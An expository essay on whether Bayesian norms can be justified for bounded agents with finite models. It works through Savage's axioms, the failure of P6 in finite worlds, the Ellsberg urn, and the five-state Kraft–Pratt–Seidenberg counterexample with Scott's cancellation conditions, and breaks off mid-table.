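# Can Bayesian norms be justified for bounded agents in finite worlds?

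## The question: Bayesian norms, finite worlds and bounded agents

Bayesianism is a family of views about how a rational agent believes, chooses and learns. Its defenders hold that such an agent's degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability, that it chooses whatever has the greatest expected utility, and that it updates its beliefs by conditioning on new evidence. The best-known defence is Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which derives both a probability and a utility from axioms on preference. One of these axioms can hold only if there are infinitely many ways the world might be. People and machines work with a short list of possibilities and limited time. It is not obvious that Savage's proof gives them a reason to follow Bayesian norms, or that some other argument does better.

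### An umbrella and three kinds of weather

A woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The day may stay dry, drizzle or pour. Each of these is a *state*, one full way the world might be as far as her decision goes. An *event* is a set of states. Rain is the event that contains drizzle and downpour. Three states make eight events, counting the impossible event (no states) and the certain one (all three). A *consequence* is what she ends up with, such as damp clothes. An *act* assigns a consequence to every state, so each row of the table below is an act. The number after each consequence is its *utility*, a measure of how much she values it.

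| | Dry | Drizzle | Downpour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, hands full (8) | dry, hands full (8) | wet to the knees (4) |
| Leave it at home | dry, hands free (10) | damp (5) | soaked (0) |

Numbers such as the 5 for damp clothes usually get their meaning from gambles, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces to Frank Ramsey and then to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. She gives damp clothes a 5 because she is indifferent between being damp for certain and taking an even gamble between the best and worst consequences in the table. The zero and the unit of the scale are a free choice, as with temperature, but the relative sizes of the gaps are not. A ranking of consequences alone would not be enough to compare gambles like those in the encyclopedia's example. There, an even gamble on prizes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3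 and beats an even gamble on prizes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. If the top prize is renumbered from 5 to 10, the ranking of the prizes stays the same, but the second gamble now averages 5 and wins.

Suppose she believes to degree 0.5 that the day will stay dry, to degree 0.3 that it will drizzle and to degree 0.2 that it will pour. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum, over the states, of the probability of each state times the utility of what the act yields there:

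- Take the umbrella: 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2
- Leave it at home: 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.5

So she should take it. On a brighter morning, when her degrees of belief are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the expected utility is 7.8 for taking it and 8.75 for leaving it at home, so she should leave it. Decision theorists call this quantity *subjective expected utility*, or SEU, because the probabilities are her own opinions and not frequencies from a weather office.

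### Three norms

The example runs together three demands that can come apart.

Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence*, and Probabilism requires credences to obey the probability axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists it as one of two core norms. Credences in the separate possibilities must be non-negative and sum to 1, and the credence in an event is the sum of the credences in the possibilities it includes. Someone who believes to degree 0.5 that it will stay dry and to degree 0.6 that it will rain breaks this norm regardless of how she acts, because her credences sum to 1.1.

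Maximising expected utility is a further step. A very cautious person might always pick the act whose worst consequence is least bad. He takes the umbrella even on the brighter morning, because at worst he gets wet to the knees with it and soaked without it. His probabilities may be fine, but he doesn't use them to weigh consequences.

The encyclopedia's other core norm is conditioning. When an agent learns only that an event E has occurred, its new credence in any event A should equal its old credence in A and E together, divided by its old credence in E. If the woman learns for certain that it will rain, her credence in a dry day drops to 0, her credence in drizzle becomes 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and her credence in a downpour becomes 0.4. Another listener who started with the same credences might respond to the news by treating drizzle and downpour as equally likely. His credences before and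 after the news are each fine on their own, but the change from one set to the other violates conditioning.

An argument may support one of these norms without supporting the others. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, examine theorems that decision theorists have used to support both Probabilism and the maximisation of expected utility. Conditioning needs further support because it concerns two times. The woman's preferences at breakfast may determine what she would choose on the supposition of rain, but it is a separate claim that she ought to stick to that choice once the rain is certain.

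### Ranking events without numbers

Many people can say that drizzle is likelier than a downpour, but hardly anyone can say whether their credence in a downpour is 0.2 or 0.23. A *comparative probability* is a ranking of events by likelihood, without numbers, that satisfies one condition, additivity. Additivity means that, for any event C that has no state in common with A or with B, A is at least as likely as B if and only if A-or-C is at least as likely as B-or-C. For example, if a dry day is likelier than drizzle, then "dry or downpour" must be likelier than "drizzle or downpour".

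Savage inferred such a ranking from choices between bets. An agent considers A likelier than B if it would rather win a prize on A than the same prize on B. Choices between bets can also reveal a ranking that violates additivity. A commenter on *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, describes an urn with 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportion. The commenter would rather bet on red than on green, and would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". Both preferences favour the bet with known odds (100 balls in 300, then 200 in 300), which seems sensible, but no probability function fits them both. If red is more probable than green, adding the probability of blue to each makes "red or blue" more probable than "green or blue", which is the opposite of the commenter's ranking.

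Here one can call the preferences confused or call additivity too strong. The commenter, who offered the urn as a counterexample to Savage, did not consider the preferences confused. So additivity is necessary for an *agreeing probability*, a probability function that ranks events exactly as the agent does, but one can dispute whether rationality requires it. Whether additivity is also sufficient for an agreeing probability is a harder, mathematical question.

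### From axioms to norms

A *representation theorem* shows that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, there exist a probability P and a utility U such that the agent weakly prefers act f to act g exactly when f's expected utility, calculated with P and U, is at least as great as g's. The agent does not need to know about either function.

Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, sets out the argument from such a theorem to a norm in three steps. First, the axioms either express demands that every sensible person should accept or impose structural conditions of little importance. Second, anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms has preferences that some P and U represent. Therefore, rationality requires degrees of belief to be probabilities and degrees of desire to be utilities. If the axioms bind every rational agent, so does whatever follows from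 them. The argument is attractive because an axiom such as "if you prefer f to g and g to h, prefer f to h" seems much easier to accept than a formula for expected utility.

Bradley himself doubts that the axioms can support so much. A critic can accept that P exists but deny that it measures the agent's beliefs, because functions that are not probabilities may reproduce the same preferences just as well under some other rule for combining them. He concludes that these theorems persuade people who already share much of the Bayesian picture but do not establish it from scratch.

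The structural conditions are where finite worlds cause trouble, and the philosopher Patrick Suppes was on to this almost at once. Suppes (1956), in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making*, considers a bread distributor who must order tomorrow's loaves tonight. There are two states, rain and no rain, and three acts:

| | 700 loaves | 800 loaves | 900 loaves |
|---|---|---|---|
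| Rain | $21.00 | $19.00 | $17.00 |
| No rain | $21.00 | $24.00 | $26.50 |

Suppes's own theory in that paper allows any number of states, but one of its axioms requires that for any two acts there be a third whose consequence in every state is halfway in value between theirs. Repeated application of this axiom requires infinitely many acts, and the distributor has only three. Suppes says that the theory does not apply to the distributor's situation, and does not call him irrational.

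This leads to a distinction between rationality axioms and structure axioms, which matters for every theorem of this kind. A *rationality axiom* constrains the agent's preferences, for example by requiring them to be transitive. A *structure axiom* requires the set of states, acts or prizes to be rich enough for the proof to work. Savage's sixth axiom, P6, is a structure axiom. It requires that the states can be partitioned so finely that changing an act on any one part never reverses a strict preference. Suppes (1960), in *Some Open Problems in the Foundations of Subjective Probability*, treats the infinity of states that P6 requires as a limit on where the theory applies, with no bearing on what it is to decide rationally. A LessWrong commenter, scmbradley, asks more bluntly how bizarre it would be to claim that the world *ought* to satisfy P6. He does allow that if the world happens to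 contain partitions that fine, perhaps a rational agent should be able to reason about them.

Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, proposes two tests for telling pure axioms of rationality from the other sort. The first is that a pure axiom must still hold when states are removed. A transitive ranking of events is still transitive after "downpour" is removed from the list, but P6 no longer holds when an infinite set of states is cut to three. The second is that the axiom must follow logically from the existence of the numerical representation. P6 fails this test too, because the woman's three-state problem has a suitable P and U even though P6 does not hold there.

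Suppes's tests catch axioms that require too much of the world, but they are less good at catching axioms that require an agent to have too many opinions. Completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two acts, passes both tests, since it survives the removal of states and since any two numbers can be compared. But Bradley reports that the philosopher James Joyce counts completeness as structural, and Bradley agrees that it is not a condition of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think that rationality constrains the judgements an agent has but does not require a judgement on every question. The common fallback is to require that incomplete preferences be *coherently extendible*, meaning that the agent could fill the gaps without violating any axiom that rationality does impose.

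### A finite universe and a finite model

"Finite world" can mean two things here.

One is a claim about physics. As scmbradley points out, modern physics is at least compatible with discrete space and time, and the visible universe is bounded, so it may have only finitely many possible configurations. He argues that, if so, Savage's theorem has no bearing on what we should believe in our world, though he suspects that a similar theorem would cover finite worlds that are large enough.

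The other is a claim about the agent's model. The woman's model has three states whatever physicists discover about space. Suppes thinks finite models like hers are the normal case. A patient whose surgeon recommends a dangerous operation weighs a few events and a couple of options, and would not be helped by imagining long runs of coin tosses. There are good reasons to keep models small. Bradley describes framing a decision as a trade-off between quality and efficiency. An agent who ignores the weather will decide badly about the umbrella, but one who also considers dust storms on Mars will run out of time for no benefit.

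Neither kind of finiteness implies the other. Someone in an infinite universe can use a three-state model, and someone in a finite universe can describe temperature with a real number and so have infinitely many states in their model. A theorem about preferences applies to the states the agent has preferences over, so the finite model is the more immediate difficulty. The finite universe matters when a Bayesian replies that the small model is only a sketch of a larger one in which the structure axioms hold, because we can then ask whether that larger model exists.

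### What a bounded agent can be asked to do

Bradley describes the agent of standard Bayesian theory as "unbounded", meaning that its attitudes are consistent, it believes every logical truth and endorses everything that follows from its attitudes, and it has a definite opinion on every relevant prospect. A *bounded agent* has limited time, memory and computing power, so it typically falls short on all of these. Being bounded is different from having a finite model, since even a small finite model can require many comparisons. A model with only ten states has 1,024 events and 523,776 pairs of events to compare. In his own unpublished experiments on belief, Suppes found the number of comparisons formidable with ten states and judged it unmanageable with 30, 40 or 50.

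Four questions, then, for any argument that claims to justify a Bayesian norm:

1. Does the argument hold when there are only finitely many states?
2. Does it yield one probability function, or many?
3. Are its premises demands of reason?
4. Can a bounded agent comply with its conclusion?

Uniqueness matters because different credences can fit the same ranking of events but favour different acts. Suppose all we know about the beliefs of the woman at the front door is that she ranks a dry day exactly as likely as rain, and drizzle as likelier than a downpour. Credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in dry, drizzle and downpour fit that ranking, and so do 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Suppose also that she can take a heavy raincoat, with utility 7 if the day is dry (it is too warm) and 8 if it rains at all. The coat's expected utility is 7.5 on both sets of credences, while the umbrella's is 7.2 on the first and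 7.6 on the second. Maximising expected utility therefore favours the coat on the first set and the umbrella on the second, and the ranking doesn't determine which set is hers. Observing her choice helps only a little. If she takes the coat over the umbrella, her probability for a downpour must be at least 1/8, but it could still be anything from there up to the limit of 1/4 that the ranking already required it to stay below.

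How hard the norms are for a bounded agent to follow depends on what counts as complying. Another encyclopedia article, also titled *Decision Theory*, presents expected utility as a standard for assessing choices, not a procedure for making them; rational agents need only act *as if* they maximised it. On that reading, the woman can comply without calculating by following the rule "dark clouds, take the umbrella", provided the rule leads to the same act as the calculation would. But if nobody can do the calculation needed to check the rule, neither she nor anyone advising her can tell whether she has complied.

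## Savage's theorem tried on a world with finitely many states

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, starts from a single relation, the agent's preference between two acts. Any assignment of consequences to states counts as an act, however odd. The umbrella table has three states and five consequences, which makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 acts, although only two of them are open to the woman at the door. Savage's axioms apply to her preferences among all 125, including one that leaves her soaked on a dry day and dry in a downpour.

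### The axioms

f ≽ g means that the agent likes f at least as much as g, and f ≻ g means that she strictly prefers f. xEf is the act that yields consequence x if event E occurs and otherwise yields whatever f yields. An event is *null* if her preferences never depend on what acts yield when it occurs, which is how she treats an event she regards as virtually impossible. In this notation, which is close to that of Abdellaoui and Wakker's *Savage for dummies and experts* (2020), the first six axioms are as follows.

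| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | She can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive. | f ≽ g or g ≽ f; if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h |
| P2 | Where two acts yield the same thing, it doesn't matter what that thing is. | xEf ≽ xEg if and only if yEf ≽ yEg |
| P3 | Learning that an event has occurred doesn't change her ranking of consequences. | If E is not null: x ≽ y if and only if xEf ≽ yEf |
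| P4 | Which event she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize. | If x ≻ y and v ≻ w: xAy ≽ xBy if and only if vAw ≽ vBw |
| P5 | She is not indifferent among all consequences. | x ≻ y for some x and y |
| P6 | If she prefers f to g, some finite partition is so fine that changing either act to x on any one part leaves that preference in place. | If f ≻ g, then for every x there is a partition E₁, …, Eₙ with xEᵢf ≻ g and f ≻ xEᵢg for every i |

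A seventh axiom, P7, covers acts with infinitely many possible consequences. Under P7, if f is at least as good as every possible consequence of g, then f is at least as good as g, and the same holds with "at most" in place of "at least". The axiom adds nothing when there are finitely many states.

Savage motivates P2 with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would, so he should buy without knowing which will win. Savage calls this the *sure-thing principle*. To make it precise, he has to define preference between two acts on the supposition that an event occurs. He does this by making the acts agree in every state outside the event and then comparing them. P2 is the assumption that the result doesn't depend on what they agree on there.

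P3 is safe only if the model describes consequences in enough detail. Suppose someone packing for a picnic prefers a bathing suit to a tennis racket until she hears that there will be no water. Her change of preference seems to violate P3, but owning a bathing suit isn't a consequence in Savage's sense. The consequences are things like a swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim, and news about the location doesn't change how she ranks those.

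For P4, Savage imagines a man holding two eggs, one brown and one white, who wins a dollar if the egg he picks is good. If he picks the brown one, he should also pick it when the prize is a penny. Savage admits that a real person might think harder for a dollar than for a penny, but he deliberately pretends that thinking takes no effort, "though that is far from the truth in actual complicated situations". He considered treating calculation as another act to decide on, but suspected that this would lead to an endless regress. A bounded agent therefore already falls outside the theory at P4, however many states the world has.

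Savage reports that when he catches himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he feels much the same discomfort as when he catches himself in a logical contradiction, and that he finds it easy to reverse one of the three preferences. He doesn't claim he can refute someone who says the axioms offend their taste. The axioms are for policing one's own decisions, so their authority over a person depends on whether that person has a similar reaction.

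### From preferences to numbers

P4 allows Savage to infer a comparative probability from choices between bets, since without it the ranking of events could change with the prize. P2 makes the ranking additive. Suppose the woman would rather bet on drizzle than on a downpour. Now let both bets pay out on a dry day as well. The bets in each pair have the same outcome on a dry day (no prize in the old pair, the prize in the new one), so by P2 she still prefers the one that includes drizzle.

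All of this works with three states. Savage uses P6 to get numerical probabilities from the ranking. Applied to bets, P6 implies that whenever A is likelier than B, there is a partition so fine that B together with any one of its parts is still less likely than A. From this he proves that for every n the states can be divided into n nearly equal parts, where "nearly equal" means that no r of the parts are together likelier than any r + 1 of them. If k is the largest number for which some k parts together are no likelier than an event, the event's probability must lie between (k − 1)/n and (k + 2)/n. If k is 30 for drizzle when n is 100, its probability is between 0.29 and 0.32, and if k is 300 when n is 1,000, it is between 0.299 and 0.302. As n grows, k/n converges. Savage defines P as the limit and shows that no other probability function agrees with the ranking.

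The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti had simply assumed that the states can be divided into any number of exactly equally likely events. Savage thought that P6 was easier to accept, though he points out that it is logically the stronger of the two. (He defends it by imagining a long run of coin tosses.)

Savage derives utility last, using a method that von Neumann and Morgenstern had already developed for lotteries with known probabilities. He first proves that the agent is indifferent between any two acts that yield the same finite list of consequences with the same probabilities, no matter which events lead to which consequence. He can then treat such acts as lotteries and measure utilities by gambles, as with the damp clothes. For any consequence between a best one and a worst one, he proves that exactly one probability p of getting the best, and otherwise the worst, makes the gamble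 as good as the consequence itself. Together P and U represent the agent's preferences, and U is unique apart from the choice of its zero and unit.

Measuring utility this way needs an event for every probability p, and a small world doesn't have them. In the umbrella table, being wet to the knees has a utility of 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, so it has to be compared with a bet that wins with probability 0.4. The woman's eight events have probabilities 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 (twice), 0.7, 0.8 and 1. With bets between the best and worst consequences, she can show only that the utility of wet knees is between 3 and 5. Abdellaoui and Wakker blame this indirect method for much of the trouble with P6. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that every probability was available, so Savage had to assume a world rich enough to provide them all. A more direct proof can use weaker conditions.

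### Why P6 fails with finitely many states

Suppose there are finitely many states and P1 to P5 hold. By P5, the agent prefers some prize x to some other consequence y. At least one state must be non-null. By P2, a finite union of null events is null, so if every state were null, she would be indifferent between x for certain and y for certain. Let m be the least likely non-null state.

1. Let g yield y in every state, and let f yield x in m and y everywhere else. Since m is not null, she prefers f to g.
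2. P6 now requires a partition such that g, changed to x on any one part, is still worse than f.
3. At least one part contains a state that is not null. This part is at least as likely as m, because m is the least likely such state.
4. So when we change g to x on that part, we get a bet on something at least as likely as m, and she likes it at least as much as f. No partition does what P6 requires.

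In the umbrella problem, m is the downpour, and the finest partition available has the three states as its parts. Adding a prize on "dry" or "drizzle" to an act that never pays makes it better than a bet on a downpour, and adding the prize on "downpour" makes it identical to that bet, so none of these changes is small enough to ignore.

The proof works even if m is not the least likely state, because at step 3 we could have picked the part that contains m. P6 therefore fails in any world, finite or infinite, where the agent considers even one state more likely than an impossible event. In a world that satisfies P6, every state has probability zero, and only infinite sets of states can have positive probability.

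Savage knew that nobody plans a whole life in one decision. He describes people as attacking simple problems by artificially confining attention to a "small world", and he admits that he can't formulate criteria for choosing one. But a small world that satisfies his axioms can be small only in its subject matter, because it must still have infinitely many states, even if it models only the weather over the next hour.

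### Infinite but not uncountable

People sometimes state the requirement too strongly and say that Savage needs *uncountably* many states, more than anyone could number off as first, second, third and so on, even in an endless list. It's an easy slip to make. His axioms guarantee an event for every probability between 0 and 1, and there are uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1, so there must be uncountably many events. But events are sets of states, and a countably infinite set already has uncountably many subsets. (When scmbradley wrote on LessWrong that P6 entails uncountably many events, he was right.)

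Wakker (1993), in *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954*, settles the matter with an example. The states are the rational numbers greater than 0 and at most 1, which form a countably infinite set. The probability of the states in any interval is the interval's length, and Wakker extends this to a probability for every set of states. If the consequences are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the utility of each is the number itself, an agent who maximises expected utility satisfies all of Savage's axioms.

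A drawback is that each fraction has probability 0, yet all of them together have probability 1. So the probabilities in an infinite list of separate events need not add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Savage accepts this because he knows of no argument that rationality requires them to add up. But it leads to some odd choices. If we number the fractions, an act can yield 1 in the first state, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. This act yields something positive in every state. But only finitely many states yield more than one millionth, and together they have probability 0, so the act's expected utility is at most one millionth. The same argument works for any other positive number, so the expected utility is 0. The agent is therefore indifferent between this act and one that yields nothing in any state.

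The LessWrong post *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* presents a general result, proved jointly with Jingni Yang, that under Savage's axioms some acts usually tie with acts that dominate them. In a finite world where every state has positive probability, an act that is better in every state always has the higher expected utility. Anyone who adopts infinitely many states to use Savage's theorem gives up this guarantee.

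### Is P6 a demand on agents?

In the comments under the 2011 LessWrong summary of Savage's book, scmbradley claimed that P6 is not a norm and that Savage's theorem is irrelevant if the universe is discrete and bounded. The reply was that P6 is partly a norm, because an agent with a given preference ought to be able to name a suitable partition, and that the rest of P6 is benign. According to the reply, the fine partitions surely exist if an agent lives forever and always has something left to be uncertain about, and if it doesn't live forever, the problem is one of bounded rationality, where even transitivity is in doubt.

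A follow-up post on the same forum, *The Savage theorem and the Ellsberg paradox*, spells out the supposed norm. If you would rather bet on A than on B, you must be able to list finitely many events, exactly one of which will occur, such that you would still rather bet on A after removing any one of them from A and adding it to B. The post likens this to being willing to pay a small premium for your choice. If you can't produce such a list, you ought to be indifferent between A and B.

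The rule is easy enough to follow with a die, but the woman with three states and no die can't follow it. She would rather bet on a downpour than on nothing. Any list she gives has an item that includes the downpour, and moving that item from the first bet to the second reverses her preference. To satisfy the rule, she would have to be indifferent between the two bets. The same reasoning applies to drizzle and to a dry day, so by additivity she would also have to be indifferent between winning for certain and losing for certain. But the post assumes from the start that she would rather win, so no pattern of preferences in her three-state world satisfies the rule together with the other axioms. Transitivity is different, because Savage could repair a violation by changing his mind about one pair of acts. The rule makes sense only as an instruction to get a bigger model, and one would need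 a separate argument that reason requires that.

The point about immortality doesn't work either. An immortal might never be certain that tomorrow will be free of comets, yet believe to degree 1/2 that no comet will ever come. If a state in her model is a complete record of comets for all time, she has infinitely many states and is always uncertain about something. But the record with no comets is a single state with probability 1/2, which is enough to make P6 fail. For P6 to hold, she would also have to give every complete history probability zero.

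The remark about transitivity is harder to dismiss. A person can't check all her preferences for cycles, and Savage avoids the problem only by assuming that thinking takes no time or effort. But if P1 is an idealisation too, we have a second premise to worry about and no more support for P6. The two premises also fail for different reasons. With more time, the woman could find and repair more of her cycles, but thinking longer about three kinds of weather would bring her no closer to satisfying P6.

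scmbradley's conclusion doesn't follow from the physics alone, since an agent in a finite universe can still have a model with infinitely many states. But his argument doesn't need the universe to be finite. Suppose an agent gives a credence of just 1% to the hypothesis that the universe has at most N possible configurations, for some enormous but finite N, and suppose that a configuration leaves nothing further to be uncertain about. Then at least one configuration has a credence of 0.01/N or more, which is tiny but not zero, so P6 fails. An agent that satisfies Savage's axioms must therefore give zero credence to any such hypothesis, which is a surprisingly firm opinion about physics for a theory of rational choice to require.

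### The urn and the sure-thing principle

P2 is compatible with finite worlds and seems to be a genuine requirement of rationality, but people dispute it too. The main example used against it is the LessWrong commenter's urn, which holds 300 balls, 100 of them red.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | win | lose | lose |
| Bet on green | lose | win | lose |
| Bet on "red or blue" | win | lose | win |
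| Bet on "green or blue" | lose | win | win |

The first two bets pay the same if the ball is blue, and so do the last two. By P2, anyone who prefers red to green must therefore prefer "red or blue" to "green or blue". Many people share the commenter's preference for red in the first pair and "green or blue" in the second. Daniel Ellsberg published a version with 90 balls in 1961. *The Savage theorem and the Ellsberg paradox* quotes him as saying that a number of sophisticated people stood by these choices after reconsidering them in the light of the axioms. Savage was one of them, at least when Ellsberg last tested him.

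The standard reply is that such a person makes inconsistent choices when information arrives in stages. One commenter on the LessWrong summary gave an example. Suppose she would pay $2 for a bet that yields $6 on red, but only $1 for the same bet on green or on blue, because she dislikes unknown odds. She is then offered a bet that yields $6 if a fair coin lands heads and the ball is green, or if it lands tails and the ball is blue. Her chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the mix of colours, so she should pay $2. But once she sees the coin, she is left with a plain bet on green or on blue, which is worth only $1 to her. She therefore pays $2 for something she knows she will soon value at $1. The commenter who had been defending the urn choices conceded the point.

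Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that anyone who counts these choices as rational must also accept sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and aversion to information, which most economists would consider absurd. The woman in the example would rather not see how the coin lands. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, answers that turning down free information can be the sensible result of a trade-off with the value of commitment. Someone who can bind herself in advance to keep the coin bet has no reason to regret the $2. She doesn't need to bind herself if she will stick to her plan anyway, but then, after seeing heads, she still values a bet on green partly by what she would have won on blue had the coin landed tails. The disagreement is about whether a rational agent may care about outcomes that can no longer happen. Those who say no have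 an argument for P2 that needs only six states (three colours times two faces of the coin), so at least this part of Savage's theory doesn't depend on an infinite world.

### Infinity as a convenience

In discussing acts with infinitely many consequences, Savage grants that a finite set, though perhaps an enormous one, would always suffice for practical purposes. The possible lengths of a human life, for instance, are finite in number if we round them to the nearest microsecond. But he argues that infinite sets, handled with care, greatly simplify problems that would be very hard to treat in finite terms, just as geometry would be much harder to study if we began by assuming that space has only finitely many distinguishable points.

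This is a good defence wherever the finite treatment would reach much the same results with more work. To extend it to P6, we would want every comparative probability on a finite set of states to agree with some probability, even if that probability were hard to find and not unique. Savage listed this as an open question in 1954. A footnote in the second edition records that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that some comparative probabilities on finite sets have no agreeing probability.

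## Five states and a ranking that no probability fits

Without P6, Savage's first five axioms still give the agent a comparative probability, which ranks events by how likely they are. The question of whether every such ranking on a finite set of states agrees with some probability predates Savage's book. *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement* (Snow, 2005) traces it to de Finetti. In a 1949 reply to George Pólya, who held that numbers should play little part in modelling belief, de Finetti conjectured that every such ranking does, even without the equally likely events he had relied on in the 1930s.

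If he had been right, a Bayesian with a finite model could have dropped P6 and still had a probability. The conjecture holds for up to four states, so if the woman with the umbrella has an additive ranking, some probability agrees with it. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted the conjecture for five states in 1959.

### Swapping two neighbours

Five horses are running and exactly one will win, so there are five states. A racegoer gives horses 1 to 5 the weights 2, 6, 10, 13 and 22, which add up to 53, and ranks events by total weight. For example, {1,3} is the event that horse 1 or horse 3 wins, and it weighs 12. All 32 events have different weights. The sixteen lightest, starting from the impossible event, are:

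∅ 0, {1} 2, {2} 6, {1,2} 8, {3} 10, {1,3} 12, {4} 13, {1,4} 15, {2,3} 16, {1,2,3} 18, {2,4} 19, {1,2,4} 21, {5} 22, {3,4} 23, {1,5} 24, {1,3,4} 25

The sixteen heaviest sets are the complements of these in reverse order, starting with {2,5}, which has weight 28. So far, dividing each weight by 53 gives a probability that agrees with the ranking.

Now the racegoer swaps the two events in the middle of his ranking, putting {1,3,4} just above {2,5}, and leaves everything else where it was. His ranking is still transitive, because swapping two neighbours keeps all the events in a single order. It is also still additive. Additivity requires a comparison to keep its direction when we add the same horses to both sides or remove horses that both sides share. The events {1,3,4} and {2,5} share no horse and together include all five, so there is nothing to add or remove.

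But look at this comparison next to three that he had already made:

| Likelier | Less likely |
|---|---|
| {4} | {1,3} |
| {2,3} | {1,4} |
| {1,5} | {3,4} |
| {1,3,4} | {2,5} |

Horses 1, 3 and 4 each appear twice in each column, and horses 2 and 5 each appear once in each column. Suppose some probability agreed with the ranking, and let p₁ be its value for horse 1, and so on. In each row, the left side would have a higher probability than the right, so the left column would have a higher total. But both columns add up to 2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅, so no probability agrees with the ranking. According to Snow, the ranking that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg constructed contains the same four comparisons.

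The racegoer satisfies P1 to P5 if there are only two consequences, a prize and nothing. Each of his 32 acts is then a bet on one of the 32 events, and he prefers the bet on the event he ranks as likelier. P1 holds because his ranking is complete and transitive, and P2 holds because it is additive. P3 holds because he thinks every horse has some chance, so replacing nothing with the prize on any possible event improves a bet. P4 holds because it is about changing the prize, and there is only one. P5 holds because he prefers the prize to nothing. So P1 to P5 don't guarantee even Probabilism in a finite world, let alone a utility.

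### Scott's condition

What else would the racegoer's ranking have to satisfy? The logician Dana Scott gave the answer in its usual form in 1964, building on Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg. Call two lists of events A₁, …, Aₙ and B₁, …, Bₙ *balanced* if every state belongs to exactly as many of the A's as of the B's. An event may appear more than once in a list. As Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, state the theorem, a ranking of the events in a finite world has an agreeing probability if and only if:

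- it is complete and transitive;
- the certain event ranks strictly above the impossible one, and no event ranks below the impossible one;
- for every n, if two lists of n events are balanced and Aᵢ is at least as likely as Bᵢ for every i from 1 to n − 1, then Bₙ is at least as likely as Aₙ.

The third item is an infinite series of *cancellation conditions*, one for each n. The racegoer violates the one for n = 4. The A's are the events on the left of the table, and the B's are the events on the right. He ranks the A above the B in each of the first three rows, so the condition requires him to rank {2,5} at least as high as {1,3,4} in the last row.

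Some shorter conditions in the series are familiar. Take the lists (A, B, C) and (B, C, A), which are balanced because they contain the same events. For these lists, the condition for n = 3 is transitivity, which means that if A is at least as likely as B, and B is at least as likely as C, then A is at least as likely as C. For additivity, take the lists ("A-or-C", B) and ("B-or-C", A), where C has no state in common with A or B. These lists are also balanced, so by the condition for n = 2, if "A-or-C" is at least as likely as "B-or-C", then A is at least as likely as B.

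The conditions are necessary. If the lists are balanced, the probabilities of the A's add up to the same total as those of the B's. The A's therefore can't be at least as probable as the B's in every row and more probable in one.

The other half of the theorem takes some linear algebra. We can write each of the racegoer's comparisons as a row of five numbers, with 1 for each horse that only the likelier event includes, −1 for each horse that only the less likely event includes, and 0 for the rest. "{4} beats {1,3}" becomes (−1, 0, −1, 1, 0). If we picture these rows as arrows in five-dimensional space, an agreeing probability is an arrow (p₁, …, p₅) that makes an angle of less than 90° with every comparison arrow. For a ranking without ties, a standard theorem guarantees that such an arrow exists unless some of the comparison arrows, each taken a positive whole number of times, add up to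 zero. If they do, the lists of events they came from are balanced. So once the impossible event is at the bottom and the certain event is above it, only a failure of cancellation can prevent a complete and transitive ranking from having an agreeing probability.

The conditions for n = 2 and n = 3 already cover a lot, and for any particular number of states, a finite part of the endless series is enough. But Ibeling and colleagues prove that no finite list of axioms works for every number of states, if the axioms can be stated only in terms of one event being at least as likely as another. However long the longest condition on the list, a big enough world has rankings that satisfy every condition on the list but violate a longer one.

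They also show that a short, finite list of axioms is enough if the axioms may add likelihoods together. An agent who used these axioms would need a new kind of opinion, such as whether {1,3} and {1,4} are together likelier than {2,3} and {4}, where horse 1 counts twice on one side. Having such opinions is much closer to starting with numbers, which de Finetti was trying to avoid.

### How many comparisons can clash

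The mathematician Peter Fishburn studied how quickly the series has to grow. For rankings of n states without ties, he defined f(n) as the smallest k such that a ranking must have an agreeing probability if no set of up to k different comparisons cancels out, even when some comparisons are counted more than once. For five states f is 4, so checking every set of up to four different comparisons, with repeats allowed, is enough to tell whether a ranking has an agreeing probability.

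Slinko's *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures* (2007) surveys the known results on f. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg had already proved that f(n) is never more than n + 1, because whenever a set of arrows in n dimensions cancels out, some n + 1 or fewer of them can also cancel out. Fishburn used a much harder construction to prove that f(n) is at least n − 1 for five or more states, and he conjectured that it is always exactly n − 1.

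In *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, Conder and Slinko (2004) confirmed this for six states and refuted it for seven. They started from the weights 27, 25, 24, 22, 19, 15 and 11, for which seven essentially different pairs of events tie. They then broke the ties so that all seven comparisons together cancel out but no six of them do. No probability agrees with the resulting ranking, but examining up to six comparisons at a time would not reveal this.

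| States | f(n), the number of different comparisons to check together |
|---|---|
| up to 4 | none, since an additive ranking always has an agreeing probability |
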